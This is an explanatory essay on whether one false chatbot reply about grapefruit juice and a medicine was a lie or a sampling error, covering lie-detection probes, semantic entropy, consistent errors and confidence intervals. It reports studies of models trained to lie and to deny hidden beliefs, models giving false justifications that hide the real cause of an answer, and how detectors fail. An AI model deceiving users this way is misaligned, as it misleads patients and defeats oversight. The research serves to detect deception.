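Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested how people judge such cases. They gave short stories to passers-by at the University of Wisconsin, and 30 people answered each version of each question. In one story, Kate has studied the date thoroughly, panics when the teacher announces that a minute is left, and writes "1603", thinking she is guessing. Of the people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87 percent said she did, but only 37 percent of those asked about belief said she believed it.

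Another of their stories is more like the patient's wrong reply. Ben reads that a bridge on his route to work is closed and plans a detour. The next morning he is enjoying his music, misses the turning and drives on towards the closed bridge. Although he was acting as if the bridge were open, 67 percent of participants said that he knew it was closed, and 50 percent said that he believed it. The sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

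Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowledge is a capacity to get something right, while belief is a tendency to act accordingly. A person can know how to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. On this account, a rate of 60 percent, or even a much lower one, is compatible with knowledge. Jonathan Schaffer and David Rose object that Kate does believe the date, because stored information must be guiding what she writes. They call this a *dispositional* belief, and agree that she lacks an *occurrent* one, which she would consciously accept at the time.

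Their distinction weakens the family's case. If Ben told a passenger, while tapping along to his music, that they would be at work in ten minutes, he would be lying only if he remembered the closure as he spoke. Lying therefore seems to require knowledge at the moment of speaking.

### Knowledge at the moment of the statement

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper on lie detection from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in the context where it makes the statement. Cooney and colleagues note that some earlier researchers counted a statement as a lie if the model held the contrary belief in any context. They chose the narrower definition because a detector looks for a signal associated with lying itself, and there may be no such signal if the model holds the contrary belief only in other contexts. A model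 trained to call the sky green, for example, may have come to believe it, or may have learned the words as a reflex.

Under the any-context definition, the "Yes" the patient received would be a lie, since the other runs contain the warning. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) similarly treats occasional correct answers from censored models as a sign that the models suppress knowledge. That inference is reasonable where censorship explains why correct answers are rare. The grapefruit model has no comparable reason to hide the warning, so its 95 correct replies in 100 are evidence that it can produce the warning, but not that it concealed the warning in the other five.

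A third definition compares each statement with what the model normally says. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's *default belief* as the position it consistently states as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They check it with five samples at temperature 1. Any statement that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if it suits a character the model is playing, such as a flat-earther. They argue that a false statement exposes users to the same risk whatever led the model to make it.

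The definition fits the grapefruit case poorly. Von Klinski and colleagues designed it to compare an ordinary assistant with a character that contradicts it. The patient was talking to the ordinary assistant, so the disputed reply could itself have been one of the samples used to establish the default. Two samples from the same prompt may contradict each other purely by chance.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that prompts can also change what a model believes. They told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, though strong contrary evidence could shift it. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. The researchers concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in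 which case its claim to be Qwen was honest. A belief that a model shows in one context may therefore be missing in another.

### One wrong reply in twenty

The order of events matters in the grapefruit case because every run starts from the same prompt, so what the model knew can differ between runs only through what it wrote during them.

Suppose first that the model doesn't reason before answering, and that its first token is either "No" or "Yes". Before that token, the network has processed the same text in every run. Apart from rounding errors, its internal state is therefore the same in the 95 runs that go right and the 5 that go wrong, and in each it assigns "No" a probability of 95 percent. The software then picks the token at random, and in 5 runs it picks "Yes". If the model knew the answer at that moment in the other runs, it knew it in these too, which supports the family. But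 nothing in the network's state favoured the false answer, which came out only because of the random draw. It is hard to find an intention to mislead in that, and the definition Ren and colleagues use requires one for a lie.

The model writes its next sentence from text that now includes "Yes". It may write that the juice has no effect on this medicine, or that doctors consider the combination safe. The random draw of "Yes" does not fully explain those claims, since the network computed them after the error and partly because of it.

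In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT often committed to an answer at the start and then produced false claims to justify it. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime and supported this by claiming that 13 times 745 made 9677. Asked in a separate conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 recognised 87 percent of its own mistakes when the researchers presented them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67 percent.

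Those models are long out of date, and a model that reasons first may catch such a mistake before it replies. But Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found related behaviour in more recent open-weight models. They used worked examples to teach models that a star marked the right option, then put the star beside a wrong one. On a question about recording data on fish, a model that had correctly chosen "a chart" switched to the starred "a graph". It explained that a graph best suited comparisons between populations and did not mention the star.

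Hopkins and colleagues labelled such explanations as lies, but they also suggest, without testing it, that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to what caused the choice. The model would then be making up a plausible reason without concealing anything. Their models also sometimes stood by their claims when challenged with a question such as "Are you sure?" If the patient had asked that and received another "Yes", the second answer would not show whether the model was lying or had made an innocent error, because the first answer would already be part of the conversation.

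The same project shows how easily researchers can mistake chance for dishonesty. Hopkins and colleagues recorded each model's answer to a neutral question, then asked again under pressure, such as from a user who preferred the wrong answer. They labelled every change towards the user's view as a lie, but many of these changes were probably random, since answers sometimes moved away from the user's view as well. When they later had GPT-5 review the cases with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed.

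### What the written reasoning can show

If the model reasoned before answering, its runs diverged before it reached the answer, and the text of the disputed run may show what the model was considering. The family's best evidence would be a passage in which the model recalls the warning and decides to tell the patient the juice is safe. Smith and colleagues consider such cases generally unambiguous. Given such a passage, the other samples would hardly matter, and the accusation would be just as strong against a model with a 60 percent rate.

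The Institute trained models to behave this way. One had learned to treat its user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose feminine word forms. When asked whether the user was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then replied that it had no information. The belief and the denial appear in the same run. A model could learn to write such reasoning without being guided by it, so Cooney and colleagues also checked that the models' hidden beliefs affected their answers to unfamiliar questions. The better of their two base models, Qwen 3.6 27B, showed the trained assumption about gender in 78 percent of these tests.

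Reasoning can also help the company. If the model confuses the medicine with a similar one that is safe with grapefruit juice, and answers "Yes" on that basis, the reply looks like an honest mistake, even though the model avoids the confusion 95 percent of the time. The case is harder if the correct warning appears in the reasoning and the model then answers "Yes" without explanation. It would be hard to argue that the model had failed to recall the warning in that run. But unlucky sampling of the final answer could produce the same text as a decision to deceive.

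The absence of a plan to deceive in a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the presence of one, because the reasoning is not always a faithful record of what led the model to its answer. Smith and colleagues warn that relying on written reasoning would classify every unstated deception as harmless. They also expect that future models may be able to deceive without writing down a plan.

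### Detectors for a single reply

A reliable lie detector could fill that gap, because it would examine the disputed reply instead of the model's record. Cooney and colleagues tested two *probes* (classifiers trained on a network's internal states), a classifier that used the model's answers to follow-up questions, and GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge that read the whole transcript, including the reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

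| Detector | Lies the model was prompted to tell | Lies the model was trained to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The three methods in the table worked fairly well when a prompt had told the model to lie, but two of them performed about as well as guessing on the trained models. The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, but that score is inflated because the researchers had discarded runs whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. This left mainly lies that a reader of the reasoning could detect. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

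Von Klinski and colleagues found another weakness, which matters when comparing two replies to the same question. In their first test with Llama 3.3 70B, the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from characters such as an astrologer, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so it tended to rank the answers the wrong way round. Their own new probe scored 0.98 in both tests.

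Their probe was trained to separate true statements from false ones, even when the prompt called for the false one. It might well flag the "Yes" in the grapefruit reply as contradicting what the model normally holds, but the family can already show that with the other 95 replies. A probe for truth is not designed to show whether the model recognised the contradiction as it answered.

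## Whether agreement among samples is evidence of knowledge

In pointing to the other 95 replies, the family assumes that a model knows whatever answer it gives consistently. If 95 patients in 100 had instead received the answer that the juice was safe, the replies would have agreed just as strongly on a wrong answer. Agreement is attractive as evidence because an expert can measure it without knowing the right answer, but this also means that agreement alone cannot show that an answer is true.

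### Taking a majority vote

Agreement can improve answers as well as help judge them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason through each problem 40 times and took the most common final answer, which they called *self-consistency*. One problem described a 60-mile bicycle trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asked for the distance between the stops. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B did not subtract the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two of its sampled chains of reasoning reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways.

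Voting among samples raised PaLM-540B's score on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, and it helped all four kinds of model the researchers tried. They thought this was because a problem often has several routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers.

Majority voting increases whatever lead an answer already has. If the grapefruit model is right in 60 percent of single runs, the majority of 41 runs will be right about 90 percent of the time. If it is right in 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 10 percent of the time. Voting works like lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of tokens. It helps only when the model already gives the correct answer more often than any other.

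*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that on modern models the gains from voting level off after a few samples, and that accuracy sometimes falls with more samples. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a test of two small models on 198 very hard science problems. Voting hurt performance on 57 percent of the problems for one model and 66 percent for the other. Agreement did not track correctness, and for the weaker model, which scored close to chance, accuracy did not rise with agreement.

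Agreement can still help in deciding which answers to trust. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps. Voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action often led to the same wrong answer across runs. When the agents answered only if all three runs agreed, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but the agents left roughly two questions in five unanswered.

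### Measuring agreement by meaning

Votes are easy to count when the answer is a number. When it is a sentence, someone has to decide which replies say the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a way to do this and to express the result as a single figure, the *semantic entropy*. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
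3. Find each group's share of the total, and calculate how widely the shares are spread.

The last step uses the standard formula for entropy:

$$SE = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of group $k$. Kuhn and colleagues calculated the shares from token probabilities, but an expert who lacks those can simply count the answers in each group. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same, and it rises as they spread out. With shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent, it is

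$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. A 95–5 split between two answers gives about 0.20 nats. The grapefruit model's 60–40 split gives 0.67, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss, so by this measure the model is almost as uncertain as it could be between two answers.

Grouping answers by meaning can greatly change the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If each wording counts separately, the entropy is 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

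The best-known test of the method appears in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024). They wanted to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call *confabulations*. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, in some runs and G12D in others. They tested six chat models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, Wikipedia, biology, Google searches and arithmetic. For each question, they drew ten answers at a temperature of 1 to calculate the entropy and one at 0.1 to check accuracy.

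Each method's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. For those models, disagreement among samples was a fairly good warning of error.

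But disagreement doesn't always mean that a model is unsure of the fact. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. An expert could make the same mistake with the answers "Avoid the juice" and "Avoid the juice for as long as you take this medicine".

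### Why the figure cannot show truth

The formula for semantic entropy does not account for whether an answer is true. The grapefruit model's semantic entropy is 0.20 whether it outputs "No" 95 times and "Yes" 5 times or the reverse.

Different patterns of answers can also have nearly the same entropy. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *KScope* that shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent and shares of 45, 45 and 10 percent both have an entropy of about 0.95 nats. A model with the first pattern gives one answer most of the time, while a model with the second splits most of its answers evenly between two.

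Xiao and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a model's answers are consistent and whether they are correct. They call its knowledge *consistent* if one answer leads, *conflicting* if two or more tie for the lead, and *absent* if no answer stands out from the rest. Consistent and conflicting knowledge can each be correct or wrong, depending on whether the true answer is among the leaders, which makes five categories. Since nobody can know something false, "belief" would be a better word than "knowledge" in "consistent wrong knowledge."

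To sort a question into a category, they draw 100 samples at a temperature of 1, spread over 20 rewordings, and apply a series of statistical tests. An answer leads if chance is unlikely to explain its advantage, which is a much weaker requirement than near-unanimity. On a question with two possible answers, 60 correct samples out of 100 would not quite rule out random guessing, so the model's knowledge would be classed as absent. With 61 correct out of 100, or 600 out of 1,000, it would be classed as consistent and correct. The categories distinguish two things that entropy conflates, but they do not settle whether a 60 percent rate is enough for knowledge.

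### When every sample is wrong

A *consistent error* is a false answer that a model gives in most or all samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) count an error as consistent only if the greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples.

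That failure follows almost directly from the definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have zero entropy. More worryingly, Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors as small ones, or slightly more. As models improve in this way, a growing share of their remaining mistakes will be impossible to detect by repeated questioning.

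Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough to matter. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, questioned a small Llama model about facts from Wikipedia and found that about 12 percent of its wrong answers were identical in all ten runs. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked only at questions on which all of a model's answers agreed in meaning, and found that in some sets of questions nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. For questions in those sets, agreement alone gives little indication of whether an answer is true.

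Agreement among a hundred replies from one model is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent sources, because the replies can all repeat the same mistake. Another model is a more useful check, because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden states of the model that gave the answer, and it scored between 0.69 and 0.86 on consistent errors. When they added the hidden states of a second model given the same answer, the scores rose to between 0.79 and 0.93.

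This can help an expert establish whether "No" is the right answer, but not what the grapefruit model knew, because the extra information comes from a different network.

### Training that narrows the answers

Agreement also depends on how the model was trained. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often all ten fell into a single group. This happened on 1.0 percent of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5 percent for the version trained to act as an assistant.

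The effect was much smaller in other families, at 5.5 percent for a small Llama model and 1.0 percent for a Mistral model. In one series of models, most of the effect appeared when developers trained on preferences between replies, and little when they trained on example replies. Raising the temperature reduced the effect but did not remove it. In Liu's main test, all ten answers fell into one group on 62 percent of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 38 percent at 1.5.

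When a model gives the same answer in 95 percent of samples, its training texts may have overwhelmingly supported that answer, or later training may have concentrated the probabilities on an answer that had only a modest lead. Liu found that token probabilities still carried some information about error when the answers had stopped varying, but the score was only 0.60.

Semantic entropy has also done badly on a fairly recent commercial model. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with seven sets of questions, and it scored between 0.48 and 0.62. Among questions that produced false answers, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39 percent for ambiguous trivia to 99 percent for financial summaries.

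The 99 percent probably overstates how consistently the models repeated their errors. Pawar and colleagues grouped two replies together if a program rated them similar enough, and two long summaries can be very similar but differ in one crucial figure. A measure that kept the degrees of similarity, instead of sorting replies into groups, scored 0.75 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, while ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.49, so the differences between replies were informative. The method of grouping also matters. In Liu's results, all the replies fell into one group for 40 percent of questions when a program compared the words, and for 79 percent when it compared numerical representations of the meaning. Anyone who testifies that a model's replies "all agreed" should explain how they judged agreement.

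Training can also make answers more varied. Li and colleagues trained three small models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer, aiming to vary only the wording. The meaning of the answers also became more varied, but mainly on questions the models got wrong. In one of the largest improvements, semantic entropy's score for a Qwen model on trivia rose from 0.73 to 0.84, though ordinary training on example answers raised it to 0.80.

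This result suggests that models hold some consistent errors less firmly than their true answers. Otherwise, training them to vary their phrasing should not have changed the false answers much more than the true ones. The evidence is indirect, because the training changed the models' parameters and may have changed what they believed. Still, it is a reason not to treat ten identical wrong answers as proof of a settled belief.

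### Whether more frequent answers are more often right

Despite these failures, the answers that models give more often tend to be right more often. Wang and colleagues found this for mathematics in 2022, and proposed low agreement as a sign that a model does not know the answer. OpenAI found the same in 2024 with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, after asking its models each question 100 times. For o1-preview, a reasoning model of that year, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy.

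These comparisons between questions support the claim that a model is more likely to be right where 95 percent of its replies agree than where 60 percent do. The family's case instead involves different replies to one question. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) examined both kinds of comparison, using open-weight Qwen and Olmo models with up to 8 billion parameters and six sets of test questions. They calculated how probable each full reply was, token by token, instead of counting answers.

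Zenn and Geiping found that, across the questions in a set, more probable replies were usually more often correct, particularly in mathematics. Among 32 replies to the same question, the pattern mostly disappeared, because the more probable replies were better on some questions and worse on others, in roughly equal measure. The relationship was stronger on questions that a model mostly got right. Counting every reply equally in a vote usually worked better than giving the more probable replies extra weight.

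The probability a model assigns to a text depends on the text's wording and length as well as on what it claims. A correct warning in unusual words could therefore have a lower probability than a short, false "Yes". If an expert ran an open-weight model and found that the exact text of the patient's reply had a low probability, this alone would not show that the model was uncertain about what the reply claimed.

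### Wrong answers that the model could have got right

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it has the right one available. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first looked for questions that small Llama, Gemma and Mistral models could answer reliably. They put each question after three worked examples, then took one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. Only 3 to 5 percent of the questions produced both right and wrong answers, so an intermediate rate such as 60 percent was uncommon under these conditions.

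They then re-asked the questions that a model had answered correctly all six times, with ordinary changes to the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when given an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" and a different worked example. Such changes produced errors in 4 to 14 percent of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of questions.

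A model might still give six correct answers by luck or habit, so Simhi and colleagues looked for independent evidence that the models had stored the facts. They shifted the models' internal states in a direction associated with correct answers, a change that adds no new facts. This corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on trivia questions that the models had previously answered reliably, but only 5 to 7 percent on questions they had always got wrong. The difference supports dividing the questions into known and unknown, although most of the errors remained in both groups.

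Some of the errors on known questions came with high certainty. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9 and 43 percent of the errors counted as certain. The same questions also produced high-certainty errors under different prompts more often than chance would explain.

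This is the best evidence here that a confident, repeatable false answer does not prove ignorance. But it comes from changing the prompt, so it doesn't show that a model given the same prompt can firmly hold to the true answer in some runs and a false one in others. It is also weak evidence that the model lied. The instruction that changed its answer from polar bear to Arctic fox gave it no reason to mislead anyone, so the new wording most likely interfered with its recall.

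### What a consistent error suggests about belief

Suppose the grapefruit model says "Yes" in 95 runs out of 100 with a neutral prompt, and the patient received one of those replies. The agreement is good evidence that the model favours "Yes", though later training may have exaggerated this preference. It is also some evidence that the model believes the juice is safe. That evidence would be stronger if the model gave the same answer when the expert reworded the question or asked it indirectly, for example by requesting a breakfast menu for someone who takes the medicine.

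None of this suggests that the model knew about the danger. The five "No" replies are little evidence that it did, because a model can occasionally answer "No" to a yes-or-no question without knowing the answer. A sincere false belief is a better explanation than a lie. The belief might come from old leaflets that permitted the juice, although Tan and colleagues do not settle what causes consistent errors and also mention biases that arise in later training. The company would then have a better defence against the charge of lying than if the model had been right 95 percent of the time, even though its product had misled far more patients.

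Evidence from outside those replies could overturn this explanation. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish errors learned from bad data from cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, though they note that the symptoms are similar. A model rewarded for pleasing a juice company would also say "Yes" repeatedly. To distinguish these cases, an expert could compare replies to a neutral prompt with replies to the service's actual prompt. If the model gave the warning in 95 percent of runs with the neutral prompt and said "Yes" in 95 percent with the service's prompt, chance could not explain the difference.

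Something in the company's prompt would have caused the false answer, but it need not be an incentive to mislead. A harmless change of wording can also turn a reliable answer into a confident error. The expert should therefore try several versions of the prompt with any such incentive removed. If the model still said "Yes", the wording would be the more likely cause. If the warning returned only when the instruction to promote juice was removed, the family would have much stronger evidence that the model had access to the truth and answered falsely because of that instruction.

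## What a measured rate of 60 or 95 percent can prove

An expert who compares a neutral prompt with the service's own prompt has only counts to work from, such as 60 correct replies in 100. That 60 percent is easily confused with the model's *true rate*, which is the share of correct replies it would give over an unlimited number of runs with the same settings. It is also easily confused with the probability that the model knew the answer.

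More samples bring the measured rate closer to the true rate, but neither rate is the probability that the model knew the answer. Suppose someone ran the grapefruit question a million times and established a true rate of 60 percent. The model certainly knew if knowledge means a rate above 50 percent, and certainly didn't if it means a rate above 90 percent. If knowledge means having the fact stored, the probability that the model knew depends on other evidence, such as a completion test, and could be 1 percent or 99 percent. If knowledge comes in degrees, whether the model knew has no yes-or-no answer, so it has no probability.

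The mistake is most tempting when a reasoning model recalls the warning in 60 runs out of 100, answers correctly in those runs, and answers wrongly in the other 40. The family is complaining about a wrong reply, so the model did not recall the warning in that run. The 60 percent chance of recall applies only to a run picked at random from all 100.

### How far a count can be from the true rate

A *confidence interval* gives a range of true rates that fit a count reasonably well. If many experts ran the same test and each calculated a 95 percent interval, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. That figure describes the method, and has nothing to do with a model being right 95 percent of the time. Three common methods give these 95 percent intervals:

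| Correct replies | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 30–90% | 31–83% | 26–88% |
| 60 of 100 | 50–70% | 50–69% | 50–70% |
| 19 of 20 | 85–105% | 76–99% | 75–99.9% |
| 95 of 100 | 91–99% | 89–98% | 89–98% |

The normal approximation is the textbook formula. For a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ samples, it gives

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

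Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations with 100 samples, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. In the table, the interval for 19 of 20 runs past 100 percent. For 10 of 10, the interval would have zero width, which would falsely imply that the model is never wrong.

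The Wilson interval is also an approximation, but it uses the scatter expected at each possible true rate instead of the scatter estimated from the measured rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. For 6 correct answers out of 10, it runs from 26 to 88 percent, because a model with a true rate of 26 percent would get six or more right only 2.5 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 88 percent would get six or fewer right only 2.5 percent of the time.

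Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, but they are usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's. With larger samples, the choice of interval hardly matters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a normal interval of 84.3 to 91.7 percent for 264 successes in 300, and a Wilson interval of 83.8 to 91.2 percent.

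The guarantee makes Clopper–Pearson harder for the other side's expert to attack in a dispute. The choice of method can decide a close case. For 60 of 100 replies, the Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 49.7 percent and Wilson's at 50.2, so only Wilson's excludes a true rate of one half. An expert should therefore name the method before counting the replies.

Small samples leave the true rate uncertain. Von Klinski and colleagues check a default belief with five samples, but even five correct answers in five are compatible with a true rate of 48 percent. Ni and colleagues used 20 samples per question, and 12 of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. This uncertainty did little harm in their work because errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of thousands of training questions, but they can't when a verdict depends on one question.

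Even 95 correct replies in 100 samples do not establish that the true rate is above 90 percent, because the confidence interval starts at 89 percent. 190 correct replies in 200 would establish it, because the interval then starts at 91 percent. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many samples. For 600 correct replies in 1,000, the interval runs from 57 to 63 percent.

An expert must assume how likely each rate was beforehand to calculate the probability that the true rate lies in some range. Bowyer and colleagues suggest treating all rates as equally likely. On that assumption, if 60 of 100 replies are correct, the true rate is about 98 percent likely to be above one half and almost certainly not above 90 percent. Someone who sets the threshold for knowledge at one half should then be about 98 percent sure that the model knew the answer, while someone who sets it at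 90 percent should be nearly certain that it did not.

None of these intervals accounts for grading mistakes. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, their automated labels matched the human ones in 86 percent of them. If a grader marked 3 percent of replies wrongly, a model with a true rate of 98 percent would score about 95 percent. With only a hundred replies to one question, experts on both sides could read them all.

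### What makes a sample independent

The intervals also assume that the samples are independent, meaning no reply influences another, and that every reply has the same chance of being correct. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people cannot supply such samples because they cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts. A model can if the expert starts a new conversation for each sample and turns off any memory of earlier conversations.

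If the expert fixes the seed, or the service stores a reply and sends it again, 100 identical replies may provide no more evidence than one sample. The model version must also stay the same throughout the test. If the company switched from a version with a 95 percent rate to one with a 25 percent rate halfway through, the expert would measure about 60 percent, even though neither version has that rate.

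Pooling runs from different wordings of a question can make the measured rate look more precise than it is. Suppose an expert tries ten wordings, ten times each, and the model always answers six of them correctly and the other four incorrectly. The total is 60 of 100, but repeating each wording added no information about how the model handles the question in general. For that purpose, the result counts as only 6 of 10, with an interval of 26 to 88 percent instead of 50 to 70. Miller recommends adjusting for this kind of repetition. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, the adjustment tripled the margin of error.

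If the dispute concerns only the exact words the patient typed, the expert can avoid this problem by running only those words. Wang distinguishes variation between answers to one question from variation between questions, and notes that only the first matters when the set of questions is fixed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made a similar point in February 2026 in *New Report*, which describes two sets of test questions, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments were valid. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on both. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each argument question, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next. A company therefore cannot defend itself in the grapefruit case by showing that its model scores 95 percent on medical questions, because its rate on the grapefruit question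 could be far lower.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce scatter, unless the lower temperature is itself the object of study. In his example, a model averages 67 percent on a true-or-false test at a temperature of 1 but 75 percent at 0, so the score at 0 doesn't describe the model at 1. If an open-weight model gives its answer in the first token, without reasoning, an expert can read that token's probability instead of sampling.

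### What guessing would produce

A model that in effect tossed a coin to answer a yes-or-no question would get at least 6 out of 10 answers right 38 percent of the time, at least 60 out of 100 about 3 percent of the time, and at least 19 out of 20 only about once in 50,000 tests. So 6 of 10 on the grapefruit question is almost no evidence that the model was doing something other than tossing a coin, while 60 of 100 would be fairly good evidence.

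But a model that lacks the fact won't necessarily answer at random, since a habit of advising caution could produce a high rate of "No" by itself. An expert can test for that by asking the same question about medicines that are safe with grapefruit juice. If the model answers "No" just as often, its answers about the disputed medicine carry no information about whether that medicine is safe. If it answers "No" in 60 percent of runs for the disputed medicine and 10 percent for the safe ones, that is much stronger evidence that it has the fact.

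Researchers build similar protection into their tests. Von Klinski and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of questions with "Yes" and "No" as the true answer. Calderon and colleagues ran each multiple-choice question eight times, with the right answer twice in each of the four positions, so a model that always chose the first option would be right only twice.

Guessing is much less of a problem with open questions. If a model picked at random from 1,000 film directors, it would have less than a one in a quadrillion chance of naming the right one in six or more of ten runs. Even if it guessed David Fincher 5 percent of the time, whatever the film, it would get six or more right for *Fight Club* in only about 3 of every million ten-run tests. Six correct answers in ten are strong evidence that the model has some information, though that might only be that Fincher made several dark thrillers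 in the 1990s. Asking about a few similar films by other directors would help to rule that out.

### How likely one false reply is to be deliberate

The family has one false reply and wants to know whether it was a lie. Suppose that 1 percent of replies in such situations are deliberate falsehoods. Suppose also that the model knows the answer, so that its other replies go wrong only through slips. If $d$ is the share of deliberate falsehoods and $s$ the slip rate among the other replies, the probability that a false reply was deliberate is

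$$P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{false}) = \frac{d}{d + (1-d)s}$$

The calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 replies:

| | Slip rate of 5% | Slip rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate falsehoods | 100 | 100 |
| Slips among the other 9,900 | 495 | 3,960 |
| All false replies | 595 | 4,060 |
| Share that were deliberate | 17% | 2.5% |

A false reply from a more reliable model is more likely to be deliberate, because that model makes fewer innocent errors. But even if the model slips only 5 percent of the time, about five in six of its false replies are innocent. The slip rate would have to fall to about 1 percent before a false reply was as likely to be deliberate as innocent.

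These results depend on a measured rate that is itself uncertain. If the expert found 19 correct replies in 20, the slip rate could be as low as 0.1 percent or as high as 25 percent. The probability that the false reply was deliberate would be 89 percent at the low rate and 4 percent at the high one, so an expert who ran the question only 20 times could honestly support either side. With 95 correct replies in 100, that probability narrows to between 8 and 38 percent.

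The assumed share of deliberate falsehoods matters just as much. With a slip rate of 5 percent, lowering that share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent reduces the probability of a lie from 17 percent to 2 percent, and raising it to 10 percent increases the probability to 69 percent. Nobody has a reliable figure for ordinary medical questions. The lying rates that Ren and colleagues measured would be far too high, because they wrote their prompts to tempt models into lying. For a service instructed to sell juice, 1 percent might be far too low.

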